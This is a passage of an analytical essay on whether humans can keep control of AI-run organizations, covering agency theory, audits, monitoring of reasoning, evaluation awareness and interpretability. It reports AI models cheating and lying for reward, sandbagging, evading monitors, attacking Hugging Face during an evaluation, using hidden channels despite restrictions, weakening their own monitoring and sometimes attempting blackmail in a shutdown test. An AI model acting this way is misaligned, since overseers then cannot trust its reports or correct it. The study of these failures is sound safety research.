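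Christiano expects these measures to drift away from what people want. AI that tries to maximize profits may eventually manipulate customers and capture regulators. AI that tries to make citizens feel safe may suppress complaints and hide police failures. Even the investors lose, because their advisers persuade them that their money is having an effect when it isn't. People would correct the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily.

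Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, doubted this half of the story because life has kept getting better since the industrial revolution, even as people have relied on more such measures and pursued them harder. This history is good evidence against a general rule that measuring leads to disaster, but weaker evidence about a future in which people no longer understand the system well enough to correct the measures.

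Christiano also fears that training will produce some AI systems that seek influence for themselves, though he doesn't know how often. These systems would score well in training, because good performance is a way to gain influence. One reason for hope is that training changes a system gradually, so it might already be doing roughly the right thing before it became sophisticated enough to scheme. But if such systems did spread, they would be hard to remove, because any test for honest behaviour would also reward the systems best at imitating it.

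At first, influence-seeking AI systems would mostly make themselves useful. Occasionally one might fail badly. For example, an automated company "may just take the money and run". Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster could cause several automated systems to fail, and their failures would push others into conditions they weren't trained for. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. If people could no longer recover from it, influence-seeking systems would have little reason to keep cooperating. He adds that if people handle every small failure well, they may never experience a medium-sized one that would persuade them to prepare.

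In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared delegating work to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. Once these workers do nearly everything, their employers can't easily reverse the decision, because the workers could resist and nobody else could do the work. Insiders would then lose along with everyone else, but a founder who expects to share a loss with eight billion people has little private reason to pay to prevent it.

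### Critch: firms that drift together

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch puts less weight on the goals of any particular AI system. In his main story, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies, in mining, construction and manufacturing, trade increasingly with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they used to audit.

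Customers are delighted for years, since the web sells them many goods very cheaply. This also protects the companies in court, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their firms serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people can't shut the companies down and depend on them for basic needs. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water or oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

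Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and then with banks that automate to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Competition to produce more could similarly lead the economy to the same outcome whichever company took each step, so fixing or closing one company would not change it. He therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate, as well as making each AI system safer.

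Christiano objected that the story seems to depend on AI systems that don't do what their owners want. He argued that an automated chief executive faithful to its shareholders would explain the problem to the board and ask for help. If oxygen were running out, faithful systems would put as much effort into securing it as into building factories. Critch replied that boards would have told their automated chief executives to consult them less because consultations slowed the company down. Each board would want the others to reverse that instruction, but they would fail to reach an agreement, and competition law could make one harder to reach.

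Critch's answer explains how boards could lose oversight better than it explains how everyone could suffocate. A company might cut its board meetings from twelve a year to two because its rivals had, even if its directors were sensible and its software followed instructions. Running out of oxygen would take a much longer series of failures, and many people would want to stop it and would have AI systems that followed their instructions to help them. Kulveit and colleagues' later argument about gradual disempowerment also relies on competition, but most of the losses it describes are less extreme.

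### Does agency theory rule this out?

In Christiano's scenario, AI systems work for people without doing exactly what those people want. Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) treats this as an agency problem. Agents can earn extra income, called agency rents, because their employers can't see everything they know and do. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. Suppose AI agents could create $100 of value, but $10 is lost to waste and the agents keep $10 as rent, so their owners get $80. If better agents double all of these figures, the owners get $160. As Hanson reads it, Christiano's scenario requires rents and losses to grow so much faster than the gains that people end up far worse off than before.

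Hanson knows of nothing in the large literature on agency that shows smarter agents are worse. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisy, when agents are hard to replace and when they can coordinate with each other. In many economic models, agents are perfectly rational and still gain only modest rents. Hanson suspects that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do better with smarter advisers. He concludes that the burden of argument is on those who think AI is radically different.

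Christiano replied that the young king is worse off if the neighbouring king gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, he has to defer to his own advisers on matters he no longer understands. Christiano also pointed out that the standard models assume the employer is perfectly rational too. He argued that an employer who can't work out what a clever agent is doing is in much the same position as one who can't see what the agent is doing. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of hidden information cause agency failures. He added that existing models of a limited employer with a perfectly rational agent don't show huge rents, and asked Christiano for a model that does.

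Christiano also denied that his scenario needs unusually large rents, which an AI might receive as extra computing power instead of money. Suppose the owners in the example spend $145 of their $160 and save $15, while the AI agents save all of their $20. The owners are richer than ever, but the agents add more to their capital each year. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer unless it leads to conflict. He and Hanson disagree partly about where the losses from delegation go. Hanson thinks they are waste, so nobody gains power from them. But if AI agents can save them, even ordinary agency costs could gradually shift power away from people.

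In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the principal-agent literature for models of agents far more capable than their principals. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal's rationality was more limited than the agent's. They also found that small changes in assumptions greatly alter the conclusions, and that most models assume courts can enforce contracts. Economists can estimate how much rent an agent might earn, but their models don't cover what the agent would do with the money, including whether it would use the money to start a conflict.

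Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a machine that is asked to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic and does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that anyone could easily write a model in which a principal rewards a result without knowing that a harmful action can achieve it. Economists may have paid little attention to such models because the conclusion follows directly from the assumption. Carlier and Davidson suggested military security as a closer comparison, since guards have killed the kings they were protecting.

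Hanson complained that anyone can dismiss any economic theory by pointing to its unrealistic assumptions, and he is right that such criticism doesn't show that AI agents will be dangerous. But if economists have almost never studied agents much smarter than their employers, they could hardly have found that such agents are a special problem. The literature is better evidence about AI agents roughly as capable as the people who supervise them, and for those agents it supports Hanson's view. Competition could also keep agents' rents low, because a firm that can copy an AI cheaply has many identical agents to choose from.

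More recent work applies the theory to AI agents but doesn't settle the dispute. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that economists' work on contracts with gaps can help explain why AI systems don't do what their designers intended. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have concepts for scheming, in which AI agents secretly pursue their own goals. This supports Hanson's view that the literature applies. But the paper also cites evidence that language-model agents are willing to deceive people and one another, and Hanson agrees that hidden actions make delegation harder.

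Even if Hanson is completely right about agency theory, much of the claim about harm remains untested because, as Carlier and Davidson note, agency rents measure only the cost to the principal. For example, an AI manager that saves its owner money by dumping waste in a river creates no agency cost if the owner is pleased.

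## Could AI make organizations easier to control from outside?

If AI agents replaced most staff, courts and regulators might have far better evidence than they have now. An AI manager that dumps waste in a river to please its owner might leave a complete record of the decision, while a human manager could give the same order over the phone and later deny it. The technical case is strong, and most of the doubt is about whether firms would let outsiders use the evidence.

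### What an investigator could do with an AI worker

Prosecutors in the Volkswagen case had to piece together who had attended which meeting. If AI agents had run the engine department, software could have logged every instruction, message and test result as it happened. Investigators wouldn't have had to rely on anyone's memory or find an employee willing to talk. A log does not reliably show why an agent acted, but managers' testimony about their own motives is often unreliable too.

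Investigators could also test an agent in ways no employee would tolerate. Suppose an agent falsifies one safety report in 200. An inspector who checks ten of its reports has about a 5 percent chance of finding a false one. An inspector with a copy of the agent could have it write a thousand reports overnight, which would raise the chance to more than 99 percent. The inspector could then change one detail at a time, such as whether the instructions mention an audit, to find out what triggers the lying. After an accident, an investigator could restore the same saved version of the agent and give it the same information again, which is impossible with a human employee.

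These tests help only if the tested model is the one in use, under similar conditions. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes Epic's software for predicting sepsis, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that would not be available when the prediction mattered. The tests were misleading even though nobody had swapped the model. A firm that wanted to cheat could pass the test with one version and run another.

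Some people expect AI to become easier to control than humans are. An employer can persuade, pay and train a person, but the owner of an AI can decide everything it sees, choose what its training rewards and alter its internal workings directly. Researchers can repeat an experiment on an AI from the same starting point, cheaply and without asking for consent, so methods of controlling AI should improve faster than methods of controlling people.

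Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, offers evidence against the idea that AI could make organizations easier to control from outside. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Even if developers solve this problem, the model's owner gains control first, and an owner who can train an agent to be honest with regulators can also train it to mislead them.

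### Reading a million messages a day

Reading the million messages that 10,000 agents might send in a day would take about 350 people. Suppose an auditor's AI reads them instead, and flags nine of the ten messages that show wrongdoing, along with one in every thousand innocent ones. At ten minutes per message, 21 people could check the roughly 1,009 flagged messages in an eight-hour day.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of AI control to work roughly this way. They think that if a person had to approve every decision, approval would become a rubber stamp, or those who followed the rule would lose out to less safe competitors. They also don't want to leave safety to the model's own judgment. Between these two extremes, they list audits, live monitoring, strict limits on what each agent can access, and simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. Their list also includes circuit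 breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a set threshold. Regulators added new circuit breakers to stock markets after the Flash Crash of 2010.

Firms apply most of these measures to their own agents. Narayanan and Kapoor see an advantage for defenders in being able to examine the internals of the system they are checking, but a regulator can do this only if the firm allows it or the law requires it. The regulator would also need AI about as capable as the firm's, and preferably a different model, because a supervisor may add little when it shares a worker's blind spots, as Anthropic's vending business showed.

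Evidence on whether public bodies are ready for this is limited. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six agencies. Data protection and cybersecurity units could veto a digital project, but were involved only at particular moments, such as when it started or used a new kind of data. Oversight mostly stopped after approval, but an agent that acts every minute needs continuous supervision. The officials also described colleagues outside the digital units as overworked and short of digital skills.

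The six people all came from one country and were recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, so they can't represent regulators in general. They were also describing how agencies oversee their own projects, but an agency that has trouble supervising its own software would probably have more trouble supervising someone else's.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Outsiders would need less access to records if AI agents refused to break the law. Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed this in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes their view that AI agents should reject illegal actions even when breaking the law would benefit the people they work for. They base it on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, an owner could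 profit by having someone else do the harm. John Nay's company, Norm Ai, takes a related approach by encoding law into AI systems.

The proposal would stop the waste dumping if the agent that books the lorry refused to send it to the river, but an agent can refuse only what it recognizes as illegal. Narayanan and Kapoor consider refusals inherently brittle for this reason. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user wants to advertise a product or steal passwords. An organization could similarly hide an illegal job from its agents by dividing it among them, so that one hires the lorry, another finds a quiet road and a third schedules the trip for midnight. Telling every agent the whole plan would help them judge it, but an attacker who took over one of them could then see more confidential data.

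Some harm may also be legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action can be harmless when one person does it but damaging when huge numbers of fast agents do. For example, large groups of agents might learn to get around rules written to stop human traders from manipulating markets. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to an AI. Delaware's draft would have courts presume intent, but that helps a court after the fact more than it helps an agent decide what to refuse.

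O'Keefe and his co-authors discuss how developers should build agents, so their article cannot show that a particular firm's agents obey the law. Owners can still choose agents that don't refuse illegal orders.

### Two firms with identical agents

Suppose two firms haul industrial waste using copies of the same agent. Proper disposal costs $2,000 a load more than dumping the waste in a river, and each firm's agents dump 100 loads a year. Each firm saves $200,000, while people downstream suffer $1 million of harm. A firm must pay for all of this harm if someone proves what happened, and both firms can afford to.

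At the first firm, every log goes straight to an independent auditor, and neither the firm nor its agents can change it. The auditor's software compares disposal receipts with the lorries' locations and has a 90 percent chance of discovering the dumping. The second firm keeps its logs private and deletes them after a month. Residents have to trace the waste themselves, with a 10 percent chance of success.

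| Who sees the logs | Chance of discovery | Expected damages | Effect of dumping on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent auditor sees all of them | 90% | $900,000 | Loses $700,000 |
| An auditor sees only the lorries the firm selects | 15% | $150,000 | Gains $50,000 |
| Nobody outside the firm | 10% | $100,000 | Gains $100,000 |

The owners of the first firm have good reason to retrain their agents, but the owners of the second would rather not know. Both can use their own logs to find an agent that wastes fuel, so the logs improve insiders' control at either firm.

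Outsiders should worry most about the firm in the middle row, because it can truthfully advertise that an outside auditor reviews its logs. An auditor may also have reasons not to look hard. Arthur Andersen, for example, audited Enron while billing it for advice on some of the deals that hid Enron's debts.

Actual rules would put a company somewhere between these firms. An AI-run company in Delaware would have to keep signed records, but any it gave to the state's committee would be exempt from the public records law. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report some serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds key limitations in that duty and warns that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. It gives the same warning about two other cases from 2026,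 one involving the software repository RubyGems and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal.

### The case that existing institutions can adapt

*AI as Normal Technology* is the fullest current statement of the view that society can handle AI with the kinds of institutions it already has. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades and believe people can keep control of it without drastic policies. A new AI method may appear suddenly, but companies still have to turn it into products, and customers have to reorganize their work around those products. Electric generators had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit.

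If AI-run organizations spread that slowly, a response lag of 10 or 25 years would be much less alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. If so, firms would still have employees who could object or talk to a journalist, and people would keep some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

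Narayanan and Kapoor's most encouraging example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, also aggressive, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. They believe that safety helped to determine which companies succeeded, and that the threat of losing a licence restrained them. But four companies are a small sample, and when a car crashes it is usually clear whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and regulators have been slow. An organization run by agents with private logs looks more like social media.

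They also expect markets to provide much of the pressure to control AI, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good for business. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) expresses less confidence, citing a prediction by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. The paper notes that this rejection hasn't happened.

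Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their view. Their May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, recommends investing in resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) rather than restricting which models companies may release. They acknowledge that this requires ordinary policymaking, which the American government does badly. By then they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself recursively.

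OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them, and used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. When this became public, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which takes a middle position between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

The Hugging Face attack complicates one part of the original argument. That argument, made in 2025, was that an AI system would have to prove reliable in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions, so a dangerous one would fail early and be redesigned. OpenAI's agents did fail early, during a test, but that failure harmed another company.

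### Could more oversight produce less control?

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) suggests that beyond some point audits and committees may reduce control, whereas the optimistic case assumes they add to it. In its account, new rules lead a firm to divide responsibility for its AI among many departments and to set up ethics committees that can't stop anything. The firm also relies more on outside vendors, whose models it cannot fully inspect. When something goes wrong, so many people have a say that nobody acts in time.

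Suppose a bank's AI lending agent starts approving fraudulent loans, and five departments must each agree to shut it down. If they decide one after another and take two hours each, the agent runs for ten more hours. Automated systems can cause large losses in far less time. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

Frimpong writes about a firm's control over its own AI, but regulators usually act through the firm. An order to stop the lending agent achieves little if the bank cannot stop it. He doesn't oppose regulation. He recommends giving someone clear authority to halt a system and writing audit rights into vendor contracts.

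Frimpong presents six propositions but tests none of them, and he calls the work conceptual. Researchers could test the central claim by running shutdown drills at similar banks and checking whether the banks with more layers of oversight take longer to complete them.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that when an AI agent assembles a piece of work from several companies' tools, the work can move to another company much more easily than the responsibility for it. They predict that firms will keep control of tasks whose results are hard to check or for which they can't transfer responsibility, such as signing off an audit. That would help outsiders, because there would still be a responsible party to find.

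They also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when a firm's decision rules move out of its official systems and into informal instructions to agents. An insurance manager might tell an agent to pass only claims above $5,000 to a human. If nobody tests the rule, compares it with company policy or records who made it, an auditor could read every log and still not know which rule was supposed to apply. The problem is plausible, but the paper's seven propositions are also untested, though it illustrates them with examples from law, medicine and other fields. Of these studies of oversight, only the one by Schmitz and colleagues collected new evidence, from six interviews.

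### When the same tools watch citizens

An AI that can read a million messages from a company's agents can do the same with messages from a city's residents. Dean Ball told Yascha Mounk in an interview that the American government generally needs a warrant to wiretap someone, but can often acquire data about people in other ways. The time needed to read such data has limited surveillance in practice, and AI largely removes that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor count mass surveillance among the most important risks if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

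Mistakes would also do more harm. If a city's residents sent 10 million messages a day, the auditor's AI in the earlier example would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. Each false alarm could bring the police to someone's home, whereas a false alarm about a company takes ten minutes of an auditor's time.

Even honest monitoring of companies would collect private information. The logs of a pharmacy's AI agents, for example, would contain customers' prescriptions and embarrassing questions. If the pharmacy also monitored its staff, the logs might reveal which employee had written to a journalist. An auditor who kept the logs outside government and removed names unless a court ordered otherwise would be safer than a government agency that received everything.

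The state's own use of AI needs a check too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the executive branch to get Congress's approval before deploying AI in certain high-risk ways. It argues that legislators can't foresee every design choice, and that it would be unwise to rely on the executive to police itself. A vote before deployment would let elected outsiders refuse, but it would have the weakness the German officials described unless someone kept checking the system after approval.

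## How much is known about the design and motives of future AI?

Many checks that outsiders might use on an AI-run organization require some knowledge of the agents inside it. For example, an inspector who sees an agent refuse an illegal order during a test needs to know whether it would also refuse at work. Hanson's case for waiting rests partly on the lack of such knowledge. In 2017, he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people understood little about the "issues, architectures, and motivations" of future AI. In a comment under the post, he added that people would be much better able to learn how to control AI once real versions existed, because these would start out small and weak.

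Real AI systems now exist, so we can check what people have learned about them. People know much more about how AI works than about what it will try to do, and they know least about what large groups of AI agents will do together.

### What has settled about design, and what could change

In 2017 nobody knew which kind of AI would lead the field. Less than two months before Hanson's post, Google researchers had published the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They had tested it mainly on translation. Someone preparing for future AI might just as reasonably have studied game-playing programs or the copied human brains that Hanson had written about.

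The leading systems of late 2026 have a broadly similar design. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and then train it to act as an assistant. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts large numbers of automatically graded tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding software that lets it use tools, gives it the results and prompts it for the next step.

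These models also write down much of their reasoning. Hashim, in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), explains that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one round of computation, so it writes intermediate results on a "scratchpad" and reads them back in. This text, called its chain of thought, helps the model solve harder problems, and investigators can read it too. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), called this a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warned that developers' later choices might remove it.

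A year later OpenAI made such a choice when it built GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In an ordinary transformer, each step of reasoning passes through all the layers and comes out as text before the next step begins. Part of Astra is a "looped" transformer, which sends its intermediate numbers back through the same block of layers several times without producing text. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn 2026) cites studies finding that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Hiding some of the reasoning also makes a model harder for competitors to copy. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that the company had limited its use of loops so that people could still read Astra's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered that other companies might go further.

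Memory could change too. Kahn describes another technique that keeps the original request and the latest few thousand pieces of reasoning but discards much of what came between, so an investigator would need a separate copy of the discarded material. Today's agents mostly remember by keeping notes, and Luna, the agent that ran the San Francisco shop, lost track of its own attendance policy. A model that kept learning on the job might remember better, but its weights would keep changing, so the model tested in March would differ somewhat from the one working in June.

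### How training produces motives

The motives that matter to outsiders are whatever a model reliably works towards, whether or not it feels anything. Developers choose the training tasks but cannot yet predict very well what motives will result. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments with opposite results.

In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure computer code. The model then behaved badly in general, and even advised a bored user to take expired medicines. In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. It cheated readily on graded tasks, but refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

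The bad habit spread to nearly everything in the first experiment but stayed within graded tasks in the second. A firm that scores its agents every day on sales or closed complaints could still be creating the conditions that brought out the cheating. Nobody seems to have tested whether an ordinary sales target has this effect.

### Tests that the model recognizes

The simplest way to study a model's motives is to put it in a tempting situation and watch what it does. But models often notice that the situation is a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a 2025 study that gave models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and measured how well they could tell the two apart. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored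 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

Anthropic admits in its 2026 risk report that models may recognize tests more often than researchers can detect, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model that recognizes a test might deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", for instance to make its release more likely or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

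Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models treated warnings in an OpenAI safety test and in comparable real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. This is the reverse of the usual fear, that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. Depending on the model, they wrote that they were in a test in 57 to 83.7 percent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real cases.

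A model's success seems to depend on what it thinks the test is about. When models guessed correctly that they were supposed to respect warnings, they succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When they guessed that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded 22.8 percent of the time, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

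This is better evidence than the simple comparison, because the test cases only roughly matched the real ones. It also means that an inspector could badly misjudge an honest agent. Still, models that scored better on the test tended to do better in real work, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. An inspector could therefore use such a test to choose between two agents, but not to estimate how often either would ignore a warning on the job.

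### Reading the written reasoning

If a model writes down its plans, researchers can read them rather than infer everything from its conduct. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning could catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading a model's reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

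Monitoring a model's written reasoning works best if the model cannot easily change what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models could not, and described this as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI published tests of how often models obeyed instructions to alter their own reasoning. When the reasoning was several hundred words long, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning.

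OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to write anything incriminating. Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's monitors. These findings come largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and considers it better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by Sol.

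Those results are hard to combine. If the monitors relied partly on written reasoning, a model that wrote fewer incriminating things would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better. Astra may well be an improvement, as OpenAI's other tests suggest, but the number of flags is not enough to tell whether it behaved better or just wrote less that was incriminating.

OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better, and models with certain design changes, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect signs of how hard a model is to monitor, and Inc. Russia reports that in some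 of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a more pessimistic post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that in a year developers will very probably no longer be able to use written reasoning for the purpose it serves now.

Even a full record of an AI's reasoning can mislead whoever reads it. The UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model monitor another by looking for violations in records of its actions, and the monitor missed 19 percent of the violations. When the institute added the complete written reasoning to the records, the monitor missed 51 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI has published neither the number of records nor an explanation. The monitor may have accepted a plausible excuse that it would not have thought of itself,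 and models from the same family may share blind spots. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise have missed.

The institute also had trouble getting independent evidence. OpenAI temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute thought made its evaluations less effective and less comparable. If a government institute that specializes in such tests has to accept such conditions, an ordinary regulator investigating a trucking firm could probably expect no better.

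### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also search a model's internal activity for content that it does not write. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked in Anthropic's models for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word. They measured how a small change in activity at one layer of the network alters the final layer, both at that point in the text and later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. They can use these averages to turn the activity at any moment into a list of words that the model is inclined to say but may never write.

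In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared on the internal list, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that the pattern helped produce the answer.

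The same method can check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognizing a test. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play an office assistant that learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it wrote that the situation was a test in 71 percent of them. When the researchers removed the internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7 percent.

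In this experiment, unlike Hsu and Arnesen's, awareness of the test made the model look safer. But after the change, the model still refused in the great majority of runs, often because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong. The researchers had also put the model in a state it would not normally be in, so the 7 percent isn't an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail a real executive.

The method is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, the unit in which models process text, which is often one word. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might bypass these patterns, much as a person can drive home without thinking about the route. Anthropic does not know what determines which concepts enter the patterns. A researcher at Google DeepMind has repeated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public, so the evidence for the method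 does not come only from Anthropic. But outsiders could apply it to Claude or Astra only if the developer let them.

### What single agents reveal about groups

Nearly all of this research examines one model at a time, but an AI-run organization might contain thousands of agents that send each other requests, and small differences in how they behave could then matter a great deal. Suppose each agent that accepts an improper request passes it on to 20 others. If each of those accepts with a probability of 4 percent, each acceptance leads to 0.8 more on average, and the request dies out after about five agents have accepted it. At 6 percent, each acceptance leads to 1.2 more, so on average the request keeps spreading until there are no new agents to reach. A test with 100 runs could not reliably tell 4 percent from 6 percent, so two models that look equally safe when tested alone might behave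 very differently in a large organization.

Real agents would be more complicated than those in the example. Some would report the request, and copies of one model would tend to accept or refuse together. OpenAI does test whether its agents carry out unauthorized requests from other agents, and the example depends on the probability that they do. But there is no tested way to predict the behavior of a whole organization from that probability. OpenAI could not satisfactorily explain even two cases in which agents and their subagents weakened safety monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

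### When ignorance is a reason to wait

Early work on controlling AI can easily prepare for a kind of AI that nobody builds. If a law to keep AI's written reasoning readable had been passed in 2017, it would have applied to almost nothing. Hanson has so far been right about how people would learn, because most of what researchers have learned about AI motives since then came from models that did not exist in 2017.

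Suppose a safeguard designed today has a 20 percent chance of working on the AI it is eventually used for, while one designed in five years has an 80 percent chance. If the harm cannot come within five years, waiting makes success four times as likely. If the harm might come sooner, waiting is still better as long as the chance of that is below 75 percent. At 75 percent, the later safeguard has a 25 percent chance of being ready in time and an 80 percent chance of working if it is, so its overall chance of success is 20 percent, the same as for the safeguard designed today.

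To use this reasoning, though, outsiders need some idea of when the harm will come, and people who know little about AI usually don't know that either. Someone who knows too little about future AI to prepare for it may also know too little to be confident that it is decades away.

Uncertainty about the size of a harm also raises the expected cost of acting late, because the harm cannot be less than zero but can be many times larger than the best guess. Suppose experts expect an accident to cost $100 million, but there is a 10 percent chance that their estimate is too low by a factor of 100. The expected cost is then about $1.1 billion (90 percent of $100 million plus 10 percent of $10 billion). A $50 million safeguard with a 20 percent chance of working would be worth buying at that expected cost, though not at $100 million, if the accident is likely to happen before anyone can design a better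 safeguard. Outsiders who buy it could still design a better one later.

Some early work doesn't depend much on how AI is designed. Chin and colleagues think staying in control requires a working control loop, the ability to change goals, and enough capacity and speed to deal with disturbances. None of these conditions is specific to transformers. Kill switches were already among the proposals Hanson discussed in 2017, and Delaware's draft calls for much the same thing. A requirement for working kill switches adopted then would still be useful, though engineers would have had to keep redesigning the switches.

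### Will the knowledge come in time?

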